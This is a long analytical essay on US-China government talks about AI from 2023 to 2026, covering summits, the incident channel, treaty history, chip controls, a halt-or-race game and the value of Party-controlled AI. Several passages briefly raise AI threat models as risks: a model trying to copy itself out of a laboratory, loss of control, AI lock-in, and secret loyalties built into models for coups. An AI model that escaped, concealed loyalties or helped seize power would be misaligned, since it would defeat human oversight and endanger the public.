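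To rely on deterrence, the two governments would need to agree beforehand that neither will suspend the emergency channel as a punishment, and to give named officials standing permission to answer. Without such an agreement, diplomatic channels are more likely to work than military ones. China's foreign ministry was slow in 2001, but it accepted messages in all of these crises, including the one in which its government had told Moscow to stop phoning.

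## What official talks between the two governments have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. By then their officials had been discussing AI for almost three years, with long gaps. Most of what outsiders know about these talks comes from readouts, the summaries each government publishes after a meeting. The American and Chinese readouts often differ, and a promise that appears in both is firmer than one that appears in only one.

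### From Bletchley to Lima

On November 1, 2023, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together, but accepted no specific duties. China's signature is therefore weak evidence of caution. The next day a smaller group, which included the United States but not China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release. In February 2025 China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which also imposed no specific duties, but the United States refused.

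Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Chhabra, who was then at the National Security Council and later argued for chip controls on Anthropic's behalf, led the American side with a State Department envoy for emerging technology. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

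McGuire says the United States sent technical experts, who met diplomats who complained about export controls. The Chinese foreign ministry's readout largely supports him. The ministry said China had objected strongly to American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The White House did not mention the restrictions in its statement, but said its officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China.

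Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration as supporting participants alongside China's diplomats. It suggests that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing the risks of AI. If so, the Chinese diplomats who brought up chips were doing what Beijing had sent them to do, though this frustrated Americans who had come to discuss models.

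The two presidents achieved more at their last meeting, in Lima on November 16, 2024, where they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the pledge in nearly the same words. In making it, China agreed to an American request. Six months earlier, an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to make such a commitment, which the United States, Britain and France had already made.

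The pledge was easy to make, because no government is known to want a machine to launch its missiles. It leaves both countries free to use AI in warning systems, in choosing targets and in advising the leader who decides. A leader with ten minutes to act on a computer's warning would have only limited control. Neither country can check what the other has built into its command systems. Even so, Asia Society described the pledge before the September 2026 summit as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

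The Geneva talks had no second round. Neither the channel nor the State Department position that helped to run it continued after the US administration changed in January 2025.

### Beijing, May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries' leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Guo said China and the United States should work together to develop AI and improve its governance for the benefit of all humanity.

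Bessent, the treasury secretary, described a narrower aim in May. He said the talks would try to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, and could begin within four to eight weeks (Quartz, 2026). In talks with that aim, the United States might ask China to restrict the open-weight models its companies publish, but neither government would need to slow its own projects.

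In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) found the same kind of difference across the whole summit. She wrote that Washington advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine, and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". The White House titled its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which fits her description.

The talks began about eighteen weeks after the summit, rather than four to eight. In July Quartz reported that China would need another month to decide which ministries should take part, and that it wanted technical discussions rather than political ones. The Americans had wanted something similar in Geneva. But the trade negotiators took charge, because they already met often. A commentary from Fudan University predicted that this would shift the AI talks toward trade, including export controls, the subject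 McGuire most wants to keep out of them.

### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25 produced the only AI agreements of 2026 that both governments put in writing. According to the White House text quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the two countries established a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". They also agreed to create a communication channel for incidents.

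The Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists the same two commitments in seventh place. The dates differ slightly, with the White House promising another session "by November 2026" and Beijing promising one "in November". The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout, as did Xinhua two months later. The name itself hardly matters, but the difference suggests that what the White House announces as agreed may not appear in what Beijing says or does.

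Outside its numbered list, China added that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Both governments described this as speeding up existing work, according to CBS News. It was therefore a promise to finish an agreement. The AI clauses did not mention the armed forces.

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but neither government has publicly defined an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) could not tell what would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. That would probably cover an AI attack on a power grid, but it might not cover a model's failed attempt to copy itself out of a Chinese laboratory. People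 worried about loss of control would most want warnings of this second kind.

Older agreements on accidents are more specific. After the Chernobyl disaster, governments wrote a convention that specifies which nuclear accidents a country must report and what information it must give, such as the time, place and likely cause. China joined it in 1987. An AI version would also need rules for companies, because a government can pass on only what they tell it.

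American officials also set limits on the dialogue. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### What each side wanted from November

China's most detailed public account of the next session came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), it says people involved in the Chinese negotiations had found the September talks too rushed to settle specifics. It then suggests three subjects:

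1. The two countries could agree on how to classify risks, including what counts as a "major" risk or a serious loss of control.
2. They could decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one.
3. They could bring more countries into the discussion.

Bessent described the American agenda in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the alert channel and said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

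The agendas overlap more than the two governments' rhetoric suggests. China's first subject would help with Bessent's, because officials need some shared idea of what loss of control means to compare tests for it. China's second subject is the closest either side has come in public to suggesting an enforceable duty. The third is the least promising, since Kratsios had already warned against anything like global governance. But Yuyuan Tantian attributes only the remark about timing to people in the negotiations, and its ideas may not have been China's official position.

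### Shenzhen, November 2026

On November 19, Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Their governments' accounts of what they agreed on AI have almost nothing in common.

Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). These remarks were warmer than the ones he made in September, but he also said that same day that he opposed, and would not allow, strong regulations that would "control and suppress" AI.

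Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", AsiaOne reported. This would extend the Lima pledge from nuclear weapons to war in general. But keeping a human "involved" is a weaker requirement than human control. An officer could arguably meet the weaker requirement by ordering an attack and then letting AI choose every target.

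Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it mentions neither the guardrails nor a military agreement. Xi may have made a general remark that Bessent took to include the armed forces, or the leaders may have agreed on more than Beijing wanted to publish. China published the nuclear pledge after Lima, so its silence this time is a good reason to treat the military agreement as tentative.

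In February 2026, before the Shenzhen understanding, both countries declined to sign a nonbinding declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain. The declaration included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, and 35 other countries signed it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work.

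Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip rules, including those on chips rented abroad, but Xi still met Trump. Beijing evidently did not make relief from chip controls a condition for discussing AI, but it might still make relief a condition for accepting limits.

### The missing session

It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. On October 8 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the session would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to "the competent Chinese department", Beijing Daily reported. On November 24, five days after the Shenzhen summit, Caixin still described the session as due that month. The description ran beside a column by Gilad Abiri, who wanted the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system.

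Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may have counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. If the two governments did miss the date, that would not prove bad faith, but it would be the second delay in a year, after the slow start that followed the Beijing summit.

Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Florida on December 14 and 15. Trump said on December 5 that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). The known agenda is mostly trade, including tariff cuts and the future of a truce that expires in January 2027. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress would probably come from the meeting between the two leaders.

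### Two ways to read the record

The table compares the bilateral meetings.

| Meeting | Announced by both governments | Announced by only one |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | That they had exchanged views | China: its objection to American restrictions. US: its concern about Chinese misuse of AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear use; prudence in military AI | Nothing of substance |
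| Beijing, May 2026 | A plan to hold talks on AI | US: the aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, an incident channel, and work on a military memorandum | US: the name "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No specific AI commitment | US: "minimum guardrails" and humans in military decisions. China: Xi's call for human control |

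Optimists point out that the two governments are at least talking about AI again. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI, and thinks practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. Analysts quoted by CBS News saw no breakthrough in September but valued the new working groups, which could keep disputes from getting worse. AI also came up at all three summits in 2026, despite the chip rules and Trump's dislike of regulation, which suggests that both leaders see some use in discussing it.

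Skeptics think the relationship has become calmer but has not changed much. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the Beijing summit that strategic competition was unchanged, and that future meetings would be about "managing tensions, testing commitments, and limiting risks". The talks are also fragile. The Geneva channel ended with one American administration, and the new one depends on trade negotiators. If the trade truce collapsed, Beijing could suspend the AI talks along with others, as it suspended military and climate talks in 2022.

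The skeptics are right about what the two governments have achieved so far, because none of these agreements limits how large or capable a model either country may build, or how fast its companies may build it. None provides for inspections of laboratories or data centers, a count of chips, or penalties for breaking a promise. The incident channel could help after something has gone wrong, and shared testing might help to prevent it, but neither would slow the race. Even the early steps in MIRI's plan, such as advance notice of large training runs, would go well beyond anything the two governments have announced.

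The hopeful reading is more useful as a guide to what China might accept. China agreed to the nuclear pledge when the United States asked for it, and it accepted an incident channel soon after American officials proposed one. Neither request required China to give up much. There is no public sign that the United States has made a more demanding request, such as a joint limit on training or mutual inspections, so the talks cannot show whether China would refuse one. Trump is the leader who has most clearly ruled out strong limits on AI, at least in public.

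## Whether Washington would keep its side, and how Beijing reads it

Most plans for cooperating with China assume that Washington would keep its promises but treat it as uncertain whether Beijing would. Chinese officials worry that Washington would not. *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, a paper China's foreign ministry published in 2023, lists agreements and organizations that the United States has left, including the Paris climate agreement and two arms control treaties.

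### The agreements Washington left

In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet missile defenses since 1972. He wanted protection against countries such as North Korea. But China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, so even a small American missile defense could have weakened China's nuclear deterrent.

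In 2019 Washington left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after accusing Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned. China had never joined it, and American officials cited China's growing missile force as another reason to leave. In 2024 the US Army took a missile launcher to the Philippines, within range of southern China. The treaty had banned launchers of that kind. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

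China was a party to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. International inspectors repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits, but Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, some of which hit Chinese companies. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran two days before a planned round of new talks with Washington, and American bombers joined the attack nine days later. This is probably the most discouraging case for a government deciding whether to open its data centers to inspectors, because Iran had accepted intrusive inspections and passed them.

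The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined, and left again in January 2026. Chinese officials also complain that Washington broke a promise it made directly to China in a 1982 joint communiqué, where it said that it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. In 1992 Washington agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, and it has kept selling weapons to the island since. American officials answer that the promise always depended on China's peaceful intentions toward Taiwan.

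They can also reply that the United States usually leaves treaties openly, as the treaties allow, and mostly complies until then. For example, it finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, though eleven years after the final deadline. Complaints about China are more often about what it does while it is still in a treaty. But even leaving openly would be a serious problem for an AI halt, because the country with most of the chips could leave and soon be far ahead.

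The American constitution is part of the reason. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, which is hard to get, so presidents joined the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement on their own authority, and a successor could leave without asking Congress. An AI agreement with China would probably take the same form. The halt MIRI proposes might have to last for decades and so outlast several presidents, starting with Trump, whose term ends in January 2029.

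### Chip rules

American chip policy has changed even within a single presidency. The Biden administration banned sales of Nvidia's best chips to China in October 2022, and a year later it banned the weaker versions Nvidia had designed to comply with the first ban. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, an even weaker chip, then allowed them again in July. Beijing then turned H20s away, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). In December Trump backed sales of the better H200.

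DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the H200 decision as part of a mutual de-escalation, in which Washington also loosened its rules on mid-range chips and Beijing suspended its controls on rare earths until November 2026. Washington tightened its chip rules again that November.

A Chinese company that had planned a data center around the H20 would have lost its supply twice in 2025, first because of Washington and then because of Beijing. This record weakens any deal that offers China chips in return for limits on training. China would have to accept the limits now, with good reason to doubt that the chips would still be arriving in three years. Delivering the chips in installments, each tied to a step China had taken, would help because neither side would have to trust the other for very long.

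### What Trump said in 2026

Flying home from Beijing on May 15, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Asked which guardrails, he said the ones "that we talk about all the time", according to QOSHE's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (2026).

He sounded very different in September, after Amodei and other executives had asked for a slowdown. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on September 13 he accepted that AI needed some regulation but said that winning would itself help with the risks. The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in The New Daily's *Trump: Only AI safeguard needed is 'high IQ president'* (2026). Clark's *Trump: Globalists Will Never Control 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that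 he also rejected "globalist" control of the technology at the United Nations, where Beijing would like governments to write the rules.

On the day of his Washington summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026)). Two days later, after the two countries had agreed on an incident channel, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He added that he would rather not work with China on the technology because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)).

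By November 20, the day after their next meeting, he was again promising "joint guardrails", and jacquesthibs quotes him as saying superintelligence "may be too super."

These statements are less contradictory than they look, because Trump seems to use "guardrails" for measures he could share with Xi without giving up much, and "brakes" for anything that would reduce the American lead. Chinese officials could reasonably expect him to agree to more hotlines and perhaps some shared tests. But they have no reason to expect him to slow American companies down, and he has said publicly that he won't.

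His administration has shown that it can stop a model quickly, a power that a slowdown would need. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing them from everyone. But because the order restricted access by nationality, it looked much like an export control from Beijing.

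### Containment or marketing

One of the two main explanations Chinese commentators have offered for American warnings about AI is that Washington wants to hold China back. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial quoted in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and quoted Amodei's prediction that his measures would widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

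The Chinese government's response is less clear. Stan presents the commerce ministry's charge of "technological hegemony" as a reply to the essay. Castillo and Chan describe it as a reply to an American accusation, made a few days earlier, that Chinese developers were distilling American models. The foreign ministry's complaint about "fearmongering" is better evidence of a response to the essay, because the ministry was answering a question about Amodei.

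The other explanation for Anthropic's call for a pause is money. In Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Yao Xu and colleagues note that Anthropic filed to sell shares on June 1, shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion, and called for a coordinated pause three days later. They also doubt that its principles are universal. Anthropic refuses to let Claude carry out mass surveillance of Americans or control fully autonomous weapons, but it reportedly sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use one of its models and plan offensive cyber operations.

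Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen researcher who used to work with Amodei, told Global Times that a company that describes AI as decisive for national security becomes "strategic infrastructure" and investors value it more highly. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, is just as suspicious of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Huang had hinted that the AI laboratories were manufacturing a problem to create demand, but his own company had just reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, nearly all of it from data centers.

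Many of these arguments come from Americans. Yao and colleagues cite David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who accused Anthropic of using fear to suppress cheaper rivals, and Sam Altman, who called the company's approach "fear-based marketing". Shultz thinks Amodei is agitating for an AI cold war and that he has no evidence that people in China ignore alignment. Trump calls the danger a hoax, so Beijing hears much the same from him as from its own newspapers.

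A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false. Yao and colleagues have a stronger objection, that Beijing would find it hard to check an American slowdown even if every laboratory wanted one. In May the Pentagon agreed with eight technology companies to run their AI on classified networks, which Chinese inspectors would be unlikely to see.

Before the September talks, Asia Times (2026) quoted Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, who expected only "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". Chen thought Trump was courting China to help his party in the midterm elections, and predicted that containment would become more obvious after the vote. The talks produced an incident channel with no definition of an incident, and Washington tightened its chip rules thirteen days after the election. Because both predictions were accurate, Chen's reading of Trump's motives is easier to believe in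 China, though they don't prove he was right.

Not all Chinese readers are hostile, though. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 articles and posts from mainland China about four Western works, including Amodei's January essay and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Of the articles and posts, 85% summarized the argument without taking a side, partly because editors left out material that might have offended. Only 18% of the pieces on Amodei's essay mentioned competition with China, and one financial outlet translated nearly all of the essay but left out the paragraph that named the Communist Party as a threat.

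The study covered technology media rather than officials, and it predated the September quarrels. But it suggests that Chinese engineers take the danger more seriously than official commentary implies. It also raises a problem for MAIM, which depends on Beijing understanding the threat. Only six Chinese articles discussed the MAIM paper, compared with more than 20 for Amodei's essay.

### The security dilemma

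Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Castillo and Chan that China fears being cut off from chips and the United States fears being cut off from rare earths. Each builds its own supply so that the other can't blackmail it, and each then sees the other's efforts as preparation for a fight.

The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis explained that it is worst when attack has the advantage over defense, so that waiting is dangerous, and outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A country that builds fortresses frightens its neighbors less than one that builds tanks.

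AI may meet both conditions. Anyone who thinks the first superintelligence will be decisive also thinks waiting is dangerous. And a large data center looks the same from outside whether it is used to design medicines, defend a power grid or attack someone else's.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, writes in Townhall that all the Chinese advisers and laboratory directors he met in Beijing brought up the same American policies and knew the bills in Congress by their sponsors' names. After complaining, they asked to talk about managing risk. Beall concludes that pressure works. But fear could also explain why they follow American policy so closely, and China could ask for talks while building its own chips as fast as possible, which is roughly what it has done.

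In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) recommend that the United States reassure China. It could fund protection that helps everyone, such as fixing flaws in widely used open-source software. This fits Jervis's analysis well, because a repaired program is purely defensive and China can inspect the repair. They also want Washington to signal that it does not intend to destabilize the Party's rule. Beijing would find that much harder to believe while prominent Americans write about using AI to spread information past China's censors.

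### Does talk of a race create one?

Brundage and Werner warn that if Beijing decided American AI threatened the Party's survival, it might take extreme steps, such as merging its efforts around one national champion or building an enormous data center much faster than the United States could. Tegmark goes further, saying that an American race virtually guarantees a Chinese one.

The usual reply is that China's ambitions are older than American talk of an AI race. The Chinese government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014. In July 2017 it published a plan to make China the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The United States had no comparable national strategy until 2019 and did not impose sweeping controls on chip exports until 2022.

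The dates show that American rhetoric did not create China's wish to lead in AI, but they don't show that China would race to superintelligence regardless of what the United States did. The 2017 plan came two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, so foreign technology probably influenced it even if foreign speeches did not.

Tegmark's claim has not held up well so far. Americans have publicly urged a Manhattan Project since 2024, and the US government made winning the race official policy in 2025, yet China's best laboratories still raise money from ordinary investors and show no sign of a crash program. Chip controls have had a clearer effect, by giving Beijing an urgent reason to speed up work it had already begun. Brundage and Werner's weaker claim, that American conduct affects how hard China races, is easier to defend.

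Talk of a race may have more influence at home. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. By September 1961, American intelligence believed the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles able to reach the United States. Washington still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviets had built enough to overtake the American total. If Bessent is wrong that the Chinese won't pause, his claim could do similar damage, because an American government that believes him will never find out that they would.

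### Halting or racing as a game

A simple game shows when fear of AI would be enough to stop two rivals from racing. Suppose each country either halts or races, and let s be the chance that a race ends in loss of control, an outcome worth zero to both. In each cell below, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff.

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 5, 5 | 0, 10(1−s) |
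| **US races** | 10(1−s), 0 | 5(1−s), 5(1−s) |

If s is 0.1, racing against a halted rival is worth 9, which beats the 5 from halting too. Racing against a racing rival is worth 4.5, which beats the 0 from halting alone. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 4.5, although both would get 5 if they halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and even perfect inspections would not solve it without penalties for racing.

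If s is 0.6, racing against a halted rival is worth 4, less than the 5 from halting together, so the best reply to a halt is to halt. The best reply to a race is still to race, for 2 instead of 0. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. The outcome is stable if both countries halt or both race, and which of these happens depends on what each expects the other to do. The best reply to a halt changes from racing to halting when s rises above 0.5, the point where 10(1−s) equals 5.

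The game also shows how sure a government must be that its rival will halt. If it thinks its rival will halt with probability p, halting is worth 5p and racing is worth 5(1−s)(1+p), so halting is better when p is greater than (1−s)/s. At s = 0.6 the government must be more than two-thirds sure, and at s = 0.9 only about 11% sure. Inspections raise p and evidence of danger raises s, so each makes the other less necessary.

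The model treats each country as one player, leaves out the option of slowing down without halting, and ignores the American lead. It also assumes that halting while the rival continues is worth nothing. If nuclear weapons or a generous winner made it worth 1 instead, a government that put s above 0.8 would halt whatever its rival did. The model also lets governments choose only once, whereas real governments could stop for a month, check on each other and decide again.

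The most important omission is the possibility that the two governments believe different values of s. Suppose Beijing believes s is 0.6 and Washington believes it is 0.1. Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, knowing this, will race too, even though it is afraid. Both might also race if each believed s was 0.6 but thought the other believed it was 0.1.

So it matters how each government reads the other's warnings. A Chinese official who thinks Amodei's essay is marketing, and that Trump's remarks about a hoax show what Americans really think, will conclude that Washington's s is low and that Washington will never stop. An American who hears Chinese officials insist on development will conclude the same about Beijing. Speeches are unlikely to correct this, because a government that only wanted its rival to stop would make the same speeches. A government would be more convincing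 if it published detailed reports of its own models' escapes, because such reports are embarrassing to publish.

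## Which would be worse: uncontrolled AI or AI controlled by the Chinese Communist Party

In the game of halting and racing, a country that halted while its rival raced scored zero, the same as if both had lost control of AI. Few people would rate those outcomes equally. Someone who would much rather live under the Chinese Communist Party than see AI wipe out humanity can accept a fair chance of a Chinese victory in return for safer AI, while someone who thinks the Party would rule forever after winning may accept almost no chance of it. These two people could want different plans even if they agreed on most of the facts about China.

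We can compare the two outcomes by assigning a value of 1 to a good democratic future, 0 to loss of control of AI, and c to control by the Party. The value of c is close to 1 for someone who thinks life under the Party would be nearly as good as life under a democracy, and negative for someone who thinks it would be worse than extinction.

### Three rankings

MIRI thinks loss of control is by far the greatest danger. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page accompanying its book, argues that it "doesn't matter" whether good or bad people build superintelligence, because an AI doesn't simply pick up the preferences of the people around it. In MIRI's view, present methods don't produce AI that does what its makers intend, so well-meaning makers would lose control as surely as dictators would. MIRI considers AI researchers less prepared than the operators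 at Chernobyl, who had a reactor that scientists understood and a safety manual, though they neglected it.

This is mainly a claim about probability. If almost nobody can control a superintelligence, the Party is very unlikely to rule with one, and a person could accept that while thinking Party rule would be horrible. Some people who share MIRI's fear add a claim about values, that nearly anyone who kept control would build a future most of us would be glad to live in. That is harder to believe, because it depends on the winner being generous.

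Amodei and Aschenbrenner treat an authoritarian victory as about as grave as losing control of AI. Amodei's January essay lists loss of control and seizure of power as separate dangers and does not say which is worse, but it says people should probably worry "substantially more" about powerful actors seizing power than about small groups using AI for destruction. By September he feared loss of control enough to want a slowdown, but only by as much as the American lead allowed.

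He then gave two reasons for thinking a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger", in a passage that Bauschard quotes. The first was that Chinese projects would run risks of misalignment that American companies were carefully preventing. The second was that if those projects avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily. The first reason is about losing control of AI, which MIRI also fears. Bauschard objects that Amodei asserts the second reason more than he demonstrates it, and asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

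Aschenbrenner wrote that he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants people to stay free to disagree and change course. A dictator with superintelligence could take that freedom away from everyone. Aschenbrenner's case therefore doesn't depend on Americans having better values.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in an essay opposing safety regulation, calling Chinese domination the "single greatest risk of AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later he and his co-authors proposed MAIM.

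Hendrycks and colleagues don't need to rank the two dangers, because in their view either one would give a government reason to sabotage a rival's project. But a threat to a state can be very different from a threat to its people. A Chinese victory might end the American government's independence but leave most Americans alive, while an uncontrolled superintelligence might kill most of them.

### Would Party rule be permanent?

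Extinction is permanent. Whether AI would make the Party's rule permanent too is a large part of the disagreement about c.

The strongest evidence that AI might help a dictatorship last comes from how past dictators fell. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings only about a tenth. Machine soldiers and police would make a coup much harder. AI surveillance would also make an uprising much harder if it found what Amodei calls "pockets of disloyalty" before they grew.

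The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian governments usually soften when a new leader no longer believes what the old one did. China softened after Mao Zedong died in September 1976. Within a month his successors had arrested his closest allies. They soon broke up the communes, and in 1981 the Party formally blamed him for the Cultural Revolution. AI could prevent this softening. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that a government could store its founders' aims in AI systems, check copies against one another for changes, and so enforce the same aims for an extremely long time. The leader might also live longer. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping telling Vladimir Putin that people might live to 150 this century.

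A Party that dominated the world would also face no outside pressure. Taiwan was a one-party state under martial law until 1987 and elected its president directly in 1996. Its rulers gave up one-party rule partly because they depended on the United States. Amodei fears that even with a balance of power between countries, each government could use its own AI to repress its own people.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI would lock in the Party's rule and policies forever. No government has ever had such tools, so nobody knows whether they would work even for decades. The people who give the machines their orders could also turn them against the leader, in a new kind of coup that might only replace one dictator with another. And the Party has changed its policies enormously while staying in power, so even permanent Party rule might not preserve today's policies.

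*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a non-American writer, suggests that repression might ease if the Party became secure, because leaders who could not be overthrown would have less reason to punish speech. The writer concedes that free speech is worth less if it can't change anything, and that entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed. North Korea's ruling family, for example, has been in power since the 1940s and hasn't relaxed much.

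The value of c depends heavily on how permanent the Party's rule would be. If the future lasts a million years and the Party's rule has a 1% chance of ending each century, that rule would last about 10,000 years on average, or 1% of the future. Even if those years were worth −0.5 on the scale above, c for the whole future would be about 0.985, provided things went well afterward. If the Party's rule never ended, c would be −0.5. So someone who cares about the very long run should dread Party rule only if it is close to irreversible. This would not reassure someone who cares mainly about people alive today and their grandchildren, because 10,000 years is far beyond their lifetimes.

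### What life under it might be worth

The same forum post comes closest to estimating c. The writer tentatively expects average welfare under the Party to be fairly high, partly because a superintelligence could help central planners avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, the 1958 campaign that led to a famine. But the writer thinks such a future would miss most of the possible value, because concern for women, minorities and animals has grown through open argument, and a state run by a few Party leaders would allow less such argument. The writer blames the system of government rather than Chinese culture, and cites Taiwan as evidence.

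Someone with these views could set c close to zero without thinking that anyone would suffer. If the best future is a thousand times better than a comfortable one, the comfortable one is worth 0.001. A future of widespread misery with a few consolations would also have a c that low, so people who agree on c may disagree completely about what life would be like.

There is little evidence either way. One commenter on the post reported a survey in which about 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme eternal punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans. These were online samples with many careless answers, and public opinion would matter little under a dictator. Another commenter was torn but thought they might slightly prefer a future dominated by the Party, partly because they considered the West's future dangerous too.

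### Unchecked power in American hands

Setting a democratic victory at 1 assumes that the winner stays democratic. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could seize power even in a democracy. A president could replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal only to him, an executive could build secret loyalties into a model that the government later relied on, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. An American leader could also use the tools that would protect a Chinese leader from a coup, and they would work equally well.

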